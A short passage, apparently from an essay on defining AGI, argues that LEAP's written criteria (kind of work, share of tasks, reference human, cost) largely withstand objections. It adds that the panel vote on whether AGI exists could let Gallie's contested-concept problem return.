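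LEAP's definition largely withstands these objections. It makes no claim about all possible problems, and it specifies the kind of work, the share of tasks, the reference human and the cost, though someone would still have to list the tasks in each occupation. It was also not written by a company that would profit from the verdict. But LEAP asks whether most of its panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and panelists could vote by their own meaning of the word instead of the written criteria. Gallie's problem could therefore return in the vote, even though the definition avoids it.
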